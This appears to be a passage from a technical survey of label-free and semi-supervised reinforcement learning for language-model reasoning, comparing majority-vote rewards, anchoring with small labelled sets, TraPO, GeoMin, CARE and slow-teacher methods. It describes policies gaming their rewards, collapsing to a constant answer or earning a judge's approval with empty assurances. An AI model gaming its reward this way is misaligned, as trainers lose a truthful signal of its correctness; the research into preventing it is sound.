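Rahman and colleagues looked for a property of the model that would explain this. A lack of variety in responses did not, since Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's. They then measured *reasoning faithfulness*, or how often the reasoning in a response supports its final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A language model labels each response as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, and the score is the share labelled aligned. A policy that derives 68.4 g but boxes 0 as its answer would score badly, so the measure could reveal that kind of collapse without labels. It would not reveal a policy whose wrong answers follow from coherent but mistaken reasoning.

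The labels depend somewhat on the judge. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75 between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-OSS-20B and 0.65 between o3 and Gemini 3 Flash.

On mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct answers had reasoning that supported them. Rahman and colleagues conclude that faithfulness predicts which models will learn from weak supervision, meaning few labels, noisy labels or none, but faithfulness alone does not explain their other results. On science, it was high for all models, and on graph tasks it was about the same for Qwen and Llama. In all three subjects, the more successful model gave more varied responses after unfaithful ones were removed. Rahman and colleagues chose this combined measure after seeing that neither faithfulness nor variety was sufficient alone, and they tested it on only a few models, so it still needs a test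 on models that weren't used to choose it.

Their fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence because they changed the model and observed the effect. They prepared four versions of the base Llama-3.2-3B model. They further pre-trained two of them on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned all four on the same 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning traces or the final solutions alone. The instruction-tuned Llama served as a comparison.

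Under the majority-vote reward, both versions fine-tuned on reasoning traces improved, while the instruction-tuned model and the versions fine-tuned on final solutions did not. The gain was modest without the extra pre-training and larger with it. Fine-tuning on traces also raised faithfulness and delayed saturation. The amount of mathematical text cannot explain the difference, because extra pre-training on 52 billion tokens of it, followed by fine-tuning on solutions alone, did not help under this reward.

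This rescue relies on a great deal of supervision. Rahman and colleagues kept only traces that ended in the correct answer, so the label-free stage followed training on 43,500 verified solutions. That is a sensible use of such data for someone who has it in mathematics but has no labels for new questions. It is unclear whether traces from mathematics would help in a field without verified solutions. It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts, because their standard run was 496 updates and Qwen2.5-3B had collapsed on science only after about 500.

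### The Model Collapse Step

Because models differ so much, He et al. propose comparing them before a full training run by how soon they collapse. They train each candidate with the majority-vote reward and record the *Model Collapse Step*, the first step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. They argue that a model that collapses later has a starting distribution in which confidence and correctness agree better, and that it should gain more from ordinary training with labels.

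They tested this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. For each, they compared the Model Collapse Step with the gain on AIME 2024 after one pass of training on DAPO with labels. They also tested a common alternative predictor, the difference between the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts and the chance of solving it in one. Models that collapsed later gained more from labels, and the collapse step predicted the gains better than the alternative. They call the correlation strong but show it in a plot without reporting a coefficient.

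Seven models is a small sample, and these fall into two clusters. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, three models collapsed at steps 14, 19 and 22, and the other four at steps 112, 128, 172 and 195. If every model in the later cluster gained more from labels than every model in the earlier one, but the order within each cluster were random, the rank correlation between collapse step and gain would still average 0.75. The test may therefore be good at rejecting unsuitable models but much worse at choosing between two promising ones.

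The seven test runs took 662 steps in total. He et al. estimate that these runs used 1.19 billion tokens and that the seven labelled runs used 6.66 billion, or 5.6 times as many. The estimate for the test runs assumes 32 questions per step. With 64, the default in most of their other experiments, the same number of steps would use twice as many tokens, and the ratio would fall to 2.8. The saving is also smallest for the best candidates. By the same estimate, training with labels takes about 38 times as many tokens as testing for the model that lasted 14 steps, but only 2.7 times as many for the one that lasted 195 steps.

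The test requires labels to determine when the model has collapsed, because reward accuracy, as He and colleagues define it, depends on the true answers. Their statement that the test needs no labels is true of the updates, which use only the votes.

Detecting the collapse probably doesn't require many labels. Reward accuracy falls from well above one half to almost zero, and a sample of a hundred labelled questions would show a drop that large. A trainer without any labels could instead record when nearly all questions receive the same final answer. On a large and varied dataset, that should happen at about the same time as the drop, but someone would have to check that the two measures rank models the same way.

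The 1% threshold also restricts the choice of questions. If a policy answers B to every four-option question, about a quarter of its votes are correct, so reward accuracy stays near 25% even when the collapse is complete. On a very small set, reward accuracy can fall below 1% without a collapse. In the run on 32 questions with wrong votes, it must have approached zero as the votes became unanimous, while accuracy on other problems improved. The test therefore needs a large set of questions with open-ended answers, such as DAPO.

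In a label-free run, the policy's accuracy peaks long before the share of correct rewards falls below 1%, so a late collapse step doesn't show when to stop training. The accelerated settings make the whole process happen earlier.

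## Anchoring the reward to a small labelled set

A suitable model and easy questions can postpone a collapse, but the reward still depends on agreement or confidence instead of correctness. *Anchoring* changes the reward by using labels for a small share of the questions.

A simpler way to use the same labels is to train on them alone, without the unlabelled questions. The unlabelled questions have helped an anchored run only if it outperforms this control, which many published comparisons omit.

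### Giving the judge some of the answers

In the self-judging runs by Rentschler and Roberts, the policy eventually learned to get the judge's approval by giving assurances. They repeated the long run with one change. For a fixed share of the training questions, they added the correct number to the judge's prompt, before the question "Is the answer correct?" On these questions the judge only had to compare two numbers. The policy's prompt never contained the answer, so the policy had no way to distinguish these questions from the rest.

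When 10% of the judging prompts included true answers, accuracy stayed stable and the late collapse disappeared. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. GSM8K has about 7,500 training questions, so 1% is about 75 answers, which a person could write in a day or two.

This result is striking, but it comes from a narrow test of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The policy already answered more than 90% of them correctly.

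Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness, but they offer this as an intuition and did not test it. A more direct explanation is that stock assurances stopped earning reward on some of the questions. The updates reinforce the policy's solutions, not the judge's verdicts, so the judge need not have learned anything. A run with known answers and a frozen judge would help separate the two explanations.

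The experiments also lacked a baseline trained on only the labelled 10%. Those roughly 750 problems may be enough to bring this model close to 90% accuracy on GSM8K, in which case the judge's verdicts on the remaining problems would have added little.

### When honest answering pays

Other researchers leave the judge out and mix labelled and unlabelled questions in one run. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, write the hybrid reward as

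$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y)=a^*(x)] & \text{if } x \text{ has the label } a^*(x)\\ r_u(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has no label}\end{cases}$$

where $r_u$ can be any label-free reward, such as the majority vote or a confidence score.

A short calculation shows how many labels this reward needs before a constant answer stops being attractive. Let $f$ be the labelled share of the questions, $m$ the average share of rollouts that match the vote, and $c$ the policy's accuracy. A policy that tries to solve every question earns $c$ on the labelled ones and $m$ on the others. A policy that always answers 1 earns 1 on every unlabelled question and, if 1 is almost never correct, nothing on the labelled ones. Honest answering earns more if

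$$fc+(1-f)m>1-f,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad f>\frac{1-m}{1-m+c}$$

| Agreement with the vote | Accuracy | Labelled share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 37.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 14.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.6% |

In the first row, with labels for 1% of the questions, honest answering earns a reward of about 0.70 and the constant answer earns 0.99. If a majority-vote run avoided collapse with so few labels, the reason would have to be how training proceeds, since the constant answer would still earn more reward. One plausible reason is that a constant answer is rare on most questions at first, so it loses almost every vote. A few labelled questions might be enough to keep it rare. Once the policy's rollouts nearly all agree, switching to a constant answer would add little reward.

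The threshold can be much lower for a judge, because RLME's reward is a log-probability. Suppose the judge assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.90 for an honest solution and 0.99 for a persuasive empty one. Switching to empty solutions then gains $\ln(0.99/0.90)\approx0.095$ per question. Suppose also that, when the judge is given the answer, it assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for a right answer and 0.01 for a wrong one. A policy that was right 90% of the time then loses $0.9\times\ln 99\approx4.1$ on each of these questions by switching. The loss outweighs the gain once the judge is given about 2.3% of the answers. With these invented but reasonable numbers, 10% would make honest solutions the best policy and 1% would not quite be enough, which fits what Rentschler and Roberts observed.

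Both calculations assume that the policy behaves the same way on labelled and unlabelled questions. A policy that has memorised the labelled answers can give those and answer 1 to every other question, which earns the full reward whatever the labelled share. Memorisation requires repeated passes over the labelled questions. Rentschler and Roberts used each question only once in their main experiment, but Yang and colleagues went through theirs many times. Accuracy on the labelled training questions would not reveal the exploit, so the trainer still needs some labels that are kept out of the reward.

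### Plain mixing adds almost nothing

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled mathematics questions, with 8 rollouts per question and no KL penalty. They report the average accuracy on six mathematics test sets, which was 19.0% before training.

Training on the 1,000 labelled questions alone raised the average to 39.4%. Adding the 3,000 unlabelled questions with a token-level entropy reward raised it by another 0.6 points, to 40.0%, while adding them with a majority-vote reward instead lowered it by 0.2 points, to 39.2%. When Yang and colleagues later repeated their best method three times, the average varied by about 0.4 points, so both differences could be noise.

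When majority voting was used, adding 1,000 unlabelled questions from outside mathematics to 1,000 labelled mathematics questions lowered the mathematics average to 35.2%, more than four points below the average with the labelled questions alone.

Labels also helped far more than a larger pool of questions. Training on 45,000 unlabelled questions with self-certainty, the best of four label-free rewards, reached 38.3%, which was still lower than training on 1,000 labelled questions. Collapse doesn't explain this gap, because Yang and colleagues used a validation set to choose the best checkpoint of every run, which gave the label-free runs the benefit of early stopping.

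### Selecting questions by their pass rates

Yang and colleagues conclude that the labelled questions should also decide which pseudo-labels to trust. Their method, TraPO, assumes that a policy which is genuinely learning to solve an unlabelled question will improve on it in much the same way as it improves on labelled ones. It works as follows:

1. In every epoch (one pass through the data), the policy answers each question eight times.
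2. For a labelled question, the trainer records the pass rate. For an unlabelled one, the trainer records a pseudo pass rate, the share of answers that match the majority answer in that epoch.
3. The recorded values form a list for each question, its *pass-rate trajectory*.
4. During a warm-up of several epochs, only labelled questions update the policy.
5. After the warm-up, the trainer averages the trajectories of all labelled questions and computes the cosine similarity between this average and each unlabelled trajectory. The measure depends on the shape of a trajectory and ignores its overall height.
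6. The trainer admits the 10% of unlabelled questions with the highest similarity, and any others above a fixed threshold. Admitted questions earn the majority-vote reward, and their trajectories join the reference average.

Suppose the labelled average over four epochs is 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60.

| Unlabelled question | Pseudo pass rates | Similarity to the labelled average |
|---|---|---|
| A, agreement rises | 0.25, 0.375, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.995 |
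| B, agreement is high throughout | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.930 |
| C, agreement falls | 0.75, 0.50, 0.375, 0.25 | 0.735 |

TraPO ranks question A first. A filter based on vote frequency would rank B first, even though the policy may have always given the same wrong answer to it.

The trajectory is most informative during the warm-up, when the votes don't influence the policy. If agreement on question A rises then, the policy is probably applying something it learned from the labelled questions. This isn't proof, since the policy could also be converging on a common mistake. After the warm-up, rising agreement is weaker evidence, because each update on an admitted question raises agreement on that question whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

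The published threshold is hard to reconcile with the published formula. Pass rates are never negative, so their cosine similarities are high even when trajectories move in opposite directions. In the example, eight rollouts can't produce a similarity below about 0.43, so a threshold of 0.4 would admit every question and 0.5 would exclude very few. Yet Yang and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 improved accuracy by more than three points. Their code may compute the similarity differently. Anyone who reimplements the method should log how many questions pass the filter.

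TraPO reached 42.6% with 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled questions, 4.3 points more than the best label-free run on 45,000 questions and 3.2 points more than training on the labelled questions alone. Labelling all 4,000 questions gave 43.1%, so training on the selected votes provided most of the gain that the missing labels would have added. The comparison with the label-free run does not control for computing time. Yang and colleagues list about 26 hours on eight GPUs for TraPO on 4,000 questions and about 11 hours for label-free training on 45,000.

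A larger run with 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled questions reached 45.6%, compared with 45.5% for a run with 45,000 labelled questions. The larger semi-supervised run scored lower on AIME 2024 (24.3% against 25.1%) and AMC (60.0% against 62.0%), although Yang and colleagues say that it beat full supervision on every benchmark. Overall, the two runs seem about equal.

### How sensitive TraPO is to its settings

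Yang and colleagues varied one setting at a time, with 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled questions.

| Setting | Values tried | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, in epochs | 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 | 39.2, 41.6, 42.6, 43.1, 42.1 |
| Share admitted by rank | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 100% | 42.6, 41.7, 38.5, 39.6, 39.2 |
| Similarity threshold | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 | 39.4, 41.9, 42.6, 39.6, 39.8 |

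The labelled questions alone gave 39.4%, so a poor choice of any one setting removes nearly the whole benefit. A warm-up of two epochs is too short for a trajectory to have much shape, and the result is no better than plain mixing. Applying the method to a new subject would require a labelled validation set to find good settings, and those labels should count as part of the labelling budget. Yang and colleagues also report the settings inconsistently, giving a warm-up of eight epochs and a threshold of 0.4 for the main run, but five epochs and 0.5 for the same 42.6% in the sensitivity tests.

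The trajectory seems to carry information that confidence lacks. When Yang and colleagues admitted exactly 30% of the unlabelled questions, selecting them at random gave 39.7%, by sequence probability 40.2%, by self-certainty 40.5% and by trajectory 41.8%.

A difference of a point or so on this model can be noise. With 1,000 questions in total, labelling 125, 250 and 500 of them gave scores of 39.7%, 40.6% and 39.1%, although more labels should not make a run worse. Training on 1,000 labelled questions and no unlabelled ones gave about the same score as the run with 125 labels. The model can evidently get from 19% to 39% with very little supervision, which is unsurprising because it also improved by 21 points on MATH-500 with random rewards. Only the few points above 39% can therefore show whether an anchoring method helps.

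The tests on other models are less informative because they lack a run on the labelled questions alone. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 17.1% and reached 20.7% with TraPO, 20.2% with labels for all 2,000 questions and 19.5% with label-free voting, which deteriorated within tens of steps. Yang and colleagues recommend TraPO mainly for models that already learn well from the labelled data, because otherwise the filter has little to match.

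### Selecting questions by the policy's internal states

In *GeoMin*, a later paper from the same group, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that TraPO discards most of the questions it could use. When they checked its selections against the true answers, 81.8% of the admitted questions had a correct pseudo-label (the majority answer), but TraPO had admitted only 12.3% of all the questions with correct pseudo-labels. They blame the missed questions on TraPO's comparison of each question's pass rate with an average over many questions. That average rises smoothly, while the pass rate on a single question fluctuates even when the policy is learning to solve it.

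GeoMin uses hidden states, the vectors that each layer of the model computes as it processes text. It takes the vector at the last token of a rollout and keeps only its direction. In the first 100 steps, the policy trains on labelled questions alone, and the trainer fits two distributions of directions, one for correct rollouts and one for incorrect ones. These are von Mises–Fisher distributions, the equivalent of bell curves for directions. If the two kinds of rollout overlap for a question, the trainer triples that question's advantages so that unclear cases have more influence on the policy's updates.

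In the remaining 300 steps, the trainer scores the unlabelled questions. For each rollout $k$, let $d_k$ be positive if its hidden states resemble those of correct rollouts more than those of incorrect ones. With $G$ rollouts, the score is

$$s=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\sigma_k d_k$$

where $\sigma_k$ is $+1$ if the rollout gives the majority answer and $-1$ if it does not. Take the eight rollouts that end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 3 and 9, where 7 is correct. If the hidden states identify every rollout correctly, with $d_k=\pm1$, the four 12s contribute $-4$, the two 7s $-2$, and the 3 and the 9 together $+2$. The score is $-0.5$, and the question should be left out. Had the four majority rollouts been correct and the others wrong, the score would be $+1$. The trainer then splits the scores into a high and a low group with a mixture of two bell curves and trains on the high group.

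In the same check, 89.5% of the questions GeoMin selected had correct pseudo-labels, and it selected 88.5% of the usable questions. For every 1,000 usable questions, it would select 885, along with about 104 questions with wrong pseudo-labels. It therefore admits more wrong pseudo-labels than TraPO in total, but they make up a smaller share of its selections.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on difficult mathematics problems, with labels for 10% of them. The average over the six mathematics test sets was 47.9% with GeoMin, 43.8% with TraPO, 43.2% with plain mixing and majority voting, and 42.7% with no labels. Training with labels for every question gave 46.7%. GeoMin also reached its best checkpoint in less than half TraPO's training time, because TraPO samples answers to all the unlabelled questions during its warm-up without learning from them.

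GeoMin keeps most of its lead over TraPO even without training on unlabelled questions. When Zhu and colleagues removed the second stage, the only one that trains on them, accuracy fell by 1.7 points to about 46.2%, which is still 2.4 points above TraPO and close to full supervision. The extra weight on unclear questions may explain this result, but the comparison has no ordinary run on the same 10% of labels to test that. Full supervision also did not use the extra weight, so GeoMin's lead over it doesn't show that selected votes are better than true labels.

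These tests also weaken the case for TraPO. Its lead over plain mixing with majority voting was 3.4 points in the original experiment, but only 0.6 here and 0.7 on an 8B Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On a 1.5B Qwen model trained the same way, TraPO scored 1.7 points lower than plain mixing.

GeoMin reached 44.2% with 1% of the questions labelled, 46.9% with 5%, 47.9% with 10% and 48.4% with 20%, so most of the benefit came from the first few per cent of labels. The runs started well, but each lasted 400 steps, about as long as the majority-vote run by Shafayat and colleagues took to peak, so they don't show that a longer run would stay stable.

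### Choosing which questions to label

TraPO and GeoMin start from a given set of labelled questions. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the trainer chooses which questions to have labelled during training, after seeing the policy's rollouts.

They first tested whether wrong votes cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics tasks with true labels, with majority votes, and with majority votes on only the questions where the vote was correct. With all the votes, accuracy rose and then fell rapidly, and label accuracy kept falling before that sharp decline. Performance remained stable without the wrong votes.

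The experiment is good evidence that wrong votes cause the damage, but removing them isn't possible in practice because identifying them requires every label. With only correct votes left, the masked run was in effect labelled training on the questions the policy already answered correctly most often.

Wrong votes are not all equally harmful. Wang, Lu and colleagues measure the harm by comparing the advantages that the true label and the pseudo-label would give to the same rollouts. If $A$ and $\tilde A$ are the two lists of advantages, the *Corrective Advantage Gap* is the distance between them:

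$$s=\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2$$

The table works this out for groups of eight rollouts when the correct answer is 7.

| Final answers | Gap | Effect of buying the label |
|---|---|---|
| 7 ×4, 12 ×2, 3, 9 | 0 | None, because the vote is right |
| 12 ×8 | 0 | None, because all advantages are zero either way |
| 12 ×4, 3 ×2, 9 ×2 | 2.83 | Cancels a harmful update |
| 12 ×4, 7 ×2, 3, 9 | 5.02 | Nearly reverses the update |
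| 12 ×7, 7 ×1 | 5.66 | Exactly reverses the update |

The gap is largest when most rollouts give the same wrong answer and the rest are correct. Once no rollout is correct, the gap drops to zero because the label has nothing to reinforce. A label therefore helps most shortly before the policy becomes certain of a wrong answer.

Under a limited budget, correcting the votes with the largest gaps improved accuracy more than any other rule tested. Training still collapsed when votes were selected at random or by rules based on the distribution of answers. The stability of the RLME runs, in which a small share of known answers was enough, may therefore not generalise. The reward may account for the difference, because getting a known answer wrong can lower an RLME policy's reward far more than losing a vote would.

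In a further test, Wang, Lu and colleagues discarded the remaining pseudo-labelled questions and trained only on the labels chosen using the gap. The policy still improved strongly, so well-chosen labels provide much of the benefit even without the votes.

Computing the gap requires the true answer, so a trainer cannot use it to decide which questions to label. The practical version, CARE, estimates the gap with two small neural networks. Their inputs include the hidden states at the end of each rollout, the response lengths and the distribution of answers. The first network estimates the probability that the majority answer is right. Questions with a high probability keep their pseudo-labels, and the trainer multiplies their advantages by that probability. For the rest, the second network estimates how many of the minority rollouts are correct, and that number determines the gap. Suppose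 four of eight rollouts end in 12, and the network gives a 50% chance that none of the other four is correct, 30% that one is, and 20% that two are. The gaps are 2.83, 4.70 and 5.02 respectively, so the expected gap is about 3.8. The trainer requests labels for the questions with the largest expected gaps and drops the others.

With labels for 20% of the questions, CARE did better than label-free majority voting on mathematics and logic tasks across several model families and sizes. It narrowed the gap to full supervision but did not close it.

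CARE also cannot match selection by the true gap, for two reasons. Selection by the true gap uses the correct answers, so it never requests a label where the vote is already right, whereas CARE does so whenever its first network rates a correct vote as unreliable. The networks also learn from the labels CARE requests, which come from questions where the first network rated the vote as unreliable. If that network rates a whole class of wrong votes as reliable, CARE will rarely collect the labels needed to correct it. Requesting labels for a few randomly chosen votes that it rates as reliable would probably help.

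A 20% budget is not small either. On a dataset the size of DAPO, it is about 3,400 labels, 20 times as many as in the validation set that Shafayat and colleagues used for early stopping.

A cheaper approach is to decide how to use each question before training begins. In DE-Venus, a software framework that includes TraPO and GeoMin, Yang and colleagues rank the unlabelled questions by the model's uncertainty and label a small sample spread across the ranking. The sample shows at what level of uncertainty the votes become unreliable, and the trainer uses it to decide which questions to drop, which to train on with pseudo-labels and which to send to annotators. Because the sample includes questions the model is confident about, it can expose confident mistakes that CARE might miss. But the trainer chooses only once, and votes that were reliable at the start can become wrong later.

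### What the unlabelled questions add

Comparison with a control trained only on the labelled questions shows the differences between the methods more clearly than comparison with label-free training. The table gives average accuracy on the six mathematics test sets.

| Method and model | Labelled questions | Labelled part alone | With unlabelled questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing with majority vote, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 of 4,000 | 39.4% | 39.2% | −0.2 |
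| Plain mixing with token-level entropy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 of 4,000 | 39.4% | 40.0% | +0.6 |
| TraPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 of 4,000 | 39.4% | 42.6% | +3.2 |
| TraPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4,000 of 16,000 | 43.1% | 45.6% | +2.5 |
| GeoMin, Qwen3-8B-Base | 10% | about 46.2%, with extra weight on unclear questions | 47.9% | +1.7 |

The gains from selected questions are modest but probably real, at least for TraPO on the model its designers used. They come from one research group's tests on mathematics with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The unlabelled questions require three to nine times as many rollouts per pass as the labelled ones, so they are worth using mainly when another label costs more than the extra computing time.

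A trainer with 1,000 labels could hold out about 200 for evaluation and first train on the other 800 alone. This run needs no pseudo-labels, is unlikely to end in a constant answer, and provides a baseline for any anchored run. If the anchored run reaches a higher peak on the held-out questions and stays there, the unlabelled questions are worth using. The comparison should use several random seeds, since these methods often differ by only a point or two.

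## Making the pseudo-labels harder for the policy to move

A policy can exploit majority-vote pseudo-labels because its own answers determine them. Taking the vote over other answers can make this harder, such as answers from an earlier copy of the policy, answers to a reworded question or answers from another model.

Most of these methods are said to keep training stable, but a short run can end before collapse starts. A test that ended at step 300 would have missed the collapse that Rahman and colleagues saw on science questions. A fair test needs a baseline that collapses under the same settings and a run that continues well past that collapse, on thousands of questions and with more than one model family.

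A collapse can also go unnoticed if the trainer checks the wrong benchmark. In *Co-rewarding*, training Qwen3-4B-Base with the majority vote cut its accuracy on MATH-500 from 73.4% to 2.8%. Its score on CRUX, a code-reasoning test that doesn't use boxed answers, only fell from 53.00% to 52.75%.

### Votes taken once, before training

The simplest way to stop the policy from moving its labels is to fix them in advance. Shafayat and colleagues sampled answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, stored the majority answer to each question, and trained the policy to match it, using new rollouts at every step. Training was much more stable than with votes recomputed during training and reached comparable accuracy, so they suggest that updating the votes may bring little benefit.

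Frozen labels remove the incentive to give one answer to everything. If 4% of the stored answers are 1, a policy that always answers 1 earns an average reward of 0.04, whereas it would earn the full reward if the labels came from a new vote over its own answers. With frozen labels, the policy can earn the full reward only by learning the stored answer to each question, including the wrong ones.

However, the stored labels can no longer improve. Suppose the stored answer to a question is 12, and the policy later learns to solve it, so that seven of eight rollouts give the correct answer, 7. The one rollout that ends in 12 gets an advantage of +2.65, and the seven correct ones get −0.38 each. A fresh vote over these rollouts would have corrected the label to 7.

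Freezing also doesn't correct labels that were wrong from the start. The fixed wrong labels that Rahman and colleagues used harmed Qwen models much more on graph tasks than in mathematics. Freezing therefore suits subjects where the starting model's vote is already right on a good share of the questions.

The evidence for stability is also thin. Shafayat and colleagues tested frozen labels on one mathematics model, and their text doesn't give the run's length. An implementer should freeze only the answers, because when He and colleagues froze the rollouts as well, their policy lost all its accuracy.

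### A teacher that follows slowly

A compromise is to let the labels improve, but slowly. In Co-rewarding-II, one of three methods in *Co-rewarding*, a separate copy of the policy casts all the votes. This copy is called the teacher. In each step:

1. The policy samples eight rollouts per question, and the teacher samples another eight.
2. The most common answer among the teacher's rollouts becomes the pseudo-label.
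3. The policy's rollouts earn 1 if they match it and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates the policy.
4. The teacher's weights $\theta_T$ move a small distance towards the policy's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_T \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_T+(1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

The factor $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during the run, so the teacher changes most at the start. GRPO with a KL penalty already keeps a reference model in memory, and the method uses that model as the teacher. The main extra computation is the second set of rollouts.

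The team trained on MATH, with 7,500 questions, and on DAPO-14k, an English version of DAPO with about 14,100 questions. The table averages the published accuracy scores on MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024 for models trained on DAPO-14k.

| Source of the labels | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of the current policy | 57.9% | 35.0% |
| Vote of the frozen starting model | 58.5% | 36.9% |
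| Vote of the slowly updated teacher | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| True answers | 65.0% | 40.7% |

The scores in the first row seem to come from checkpoints saved before the collapse, because the published scores for Qwen3-4B-Base match those listed as "before training collapse". The table therefore fairly compares the teacher with a majority-vote run stopped before it collapsed. The slowly updated teacher gained two to three points over the frozen one. The frozen teacher's label accuracy stayed nearly flat, at around 25% for Qwen3-4B-Base, while the updated teacher's kept rising. Updating the teacher therefore recovers some of the improvement lost by freezing the labels.

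Co-rewarding-II has the best stability result of any method in this group. It stayed stable on every model, including several Qwen models and one Llama model, while majority voting, self-certainty and an entropy reward all collapsed on both datasets. But the runs on DAPO-14k lasted only 300 to 330 steps, or about three passes through the data.

The test's short length matters because of the schedule for $\alpha$. Under the published formula, the starting model still makes up about 23% of the teacher's weights after 300 steps, and policies from the first half of the run make up another 54%. The votes at the end of the test therefore came largely from an early model. In a 3,000-step run on the same schedule, the starting model's share would be nearly zero, and the teacher would have far more time to take on the policy's mistakes.

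A constant answer still earns the full reward once both the policy and the teacher give it. The teacher only makes this state harder to reach, because a policy that changes first loses reward until the teacher catches up. If the policy gradually comes to prefer the same answer to every question, the teacher could follow it without the policy ever losing much reward.

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *M-GRPO*, give the slow copy a smaller role. By default, 24 rollouts per question come from the policy and 8 from the copy, and all 32 vote together. Suppose the copy always answers 7, and the policy's rollouts are split between 7 and 12. If only the policy voted, 12 would need 13 of the 24 rollouts to win. With the copy's eight votes for 7, it needs 17, so a policy that answers 12 in three quarters of its rollouts can still outvote the copy.

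They add a filter against overconfident rollouts. Before the vote on each question, the trainer computes the entropy of every rollout and drops those with entropy below $Q_1-0.75\,(Q_3-Q_1)$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles of those entropies. If the quartiles are 0.30 and 0.50, the cutoff is 0.15. Because the cutoff is relative to the other rollouts, the filter removes a few unusually certain ones but cannot stop a decline in entropy that affects them all.

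When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on MATH with plain majority voting, its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 79.2% and ended at 47.5%. With M-GRPO it ended at 79.7%, and the filter made almost no difference on this test. M-GRPO therefore kept accuracy close to the baseline's peak but hardly raised it. The comparison somewhat favors the baseline, whose best scores match those of a run with 64 rollouts. With 32 rollouts, plain voting peaked at 74.1%.

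Sampling more rollouts per group slowed the decline and could raise the peak, but the policy still collapsed, as one would expect if it assigns higher probability to wrong answers on average.

The evidence that M-GRPO prevents collapse into a constant answer is weaker. In Bai and colleagues' reproductions of majority voting with Qwen2.5 models, the training reward rose and then crashed together with accuracy, which suggests an ordinary training failure. The baseline's final score of 47.5% on MATH-500 is also far too high for a policy that gives the same answer to every problem. The stable runs cover three sizes of Qwen3 but no other model family or training set, and the text does not state the number of training steps. The text also reports 40.09% for M-GRPO on GPQA, while the results table lists 37.72%.

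### Votes on a reworded question

Co-rewarding-I still takes pseudo-labels from the current policy's majority vote, but the vote is on a different version of the problem. Before training, Qwen3-32B rewrites every problem with a new setting and the same answer. For example, a problem about Sam, who earns $60 for each day he works and loses $30 for each day he doesn't, becomes one about a contractor who pays a fine for delays. The policy answers both versions, and the majority answer to each is the pseudo-label for the other.

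Voting on a reworded version of the question should help with mistakes that depend on the wording. If the policy misreads the original and answers 12, it may not misread the new version, and the vote there can correct the mistake. Rewording doesn't help against a policy that answers 1 to everything, because that policy answers 1 to both versions and earns the full reward, as it would under the plain vote.

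This difference matches the distinction in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* between errors that vary from question to question and errors with a component shared across a batch. Rewording can break up some of the question-specific errors, but a general preference for the number 1 is a shared error, like the preference in Ding's theory.

The results fit this reasoning. Co-rewarding-I stayed stable on MATH, in runs of 170 to 220 steps, but collapsed on DAPO-14k. *Co-rewarding* suggests that rewriting changed the MATH problems more than the DAPO-14k problems. Scores from a language model support this, with sentence complexity increasing by 9.05% for MATH and 4.19% for DAPO-14k. But DAPO-14k is also harder and almost twice as large, and its runs lasted longer, so any of these differences could explain the collapse.

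Part of the gain in accuracy comes from having twice as many questions. Training Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH with plain voting raised the average over the same four test sets to 58.6%. Plain voting on the original and rewritten questions together gave 59.8%, and exchanging the labels between the two versions gave 60.3%. For Llama, the corresponding averages were 38.8%, 40.0% and 40.9%.

The method also needs a capable model to rewrite the questions. Qwen3-8B produced usable rewrites for nearly all of them, but Qwen3-1.7B did so for only 27%. Co-rewarding-III combines the rewritten questions with the slow teacher. On DAPO-14k it averaged 61.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base and 38.9% for Llama, about as well as the teacher alone.

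### A second vote after unlearning

*Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collects a second set of answers from a temporary, modified copy of the policy. The policy first answers each question 16 times. The trainer then copies the policy and takes one gradient step on the copy with the loss $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of each token in those answers. This makes the copy less likely to repeat them. The copy answers each question another 16 times, and the trainer then discards it.

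If $p_0(a)$ and $p_1(a)$ are the shares of answer $a$ in the two sets, the pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both shares are reasonably high. Suppose the eight rollouts end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 3 and 9, where 7 is correct, and the altered copy gives 12 once and 7 three times in eight attempts. Then 12 scores 0.20 and 7 scores 0.30, so 7 becomes the pseudo-label.

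Rollouts that match the pseudo-label receive a reward of 1, those that match the ordinary majority answer receive 0.5, and the rest receive 0. In the example, the advantages are +1.41 for 7, 0 for 12, and −1.41 for 3 and 9. Ordinary majority voting would have reinforced 12 and penalised 7.

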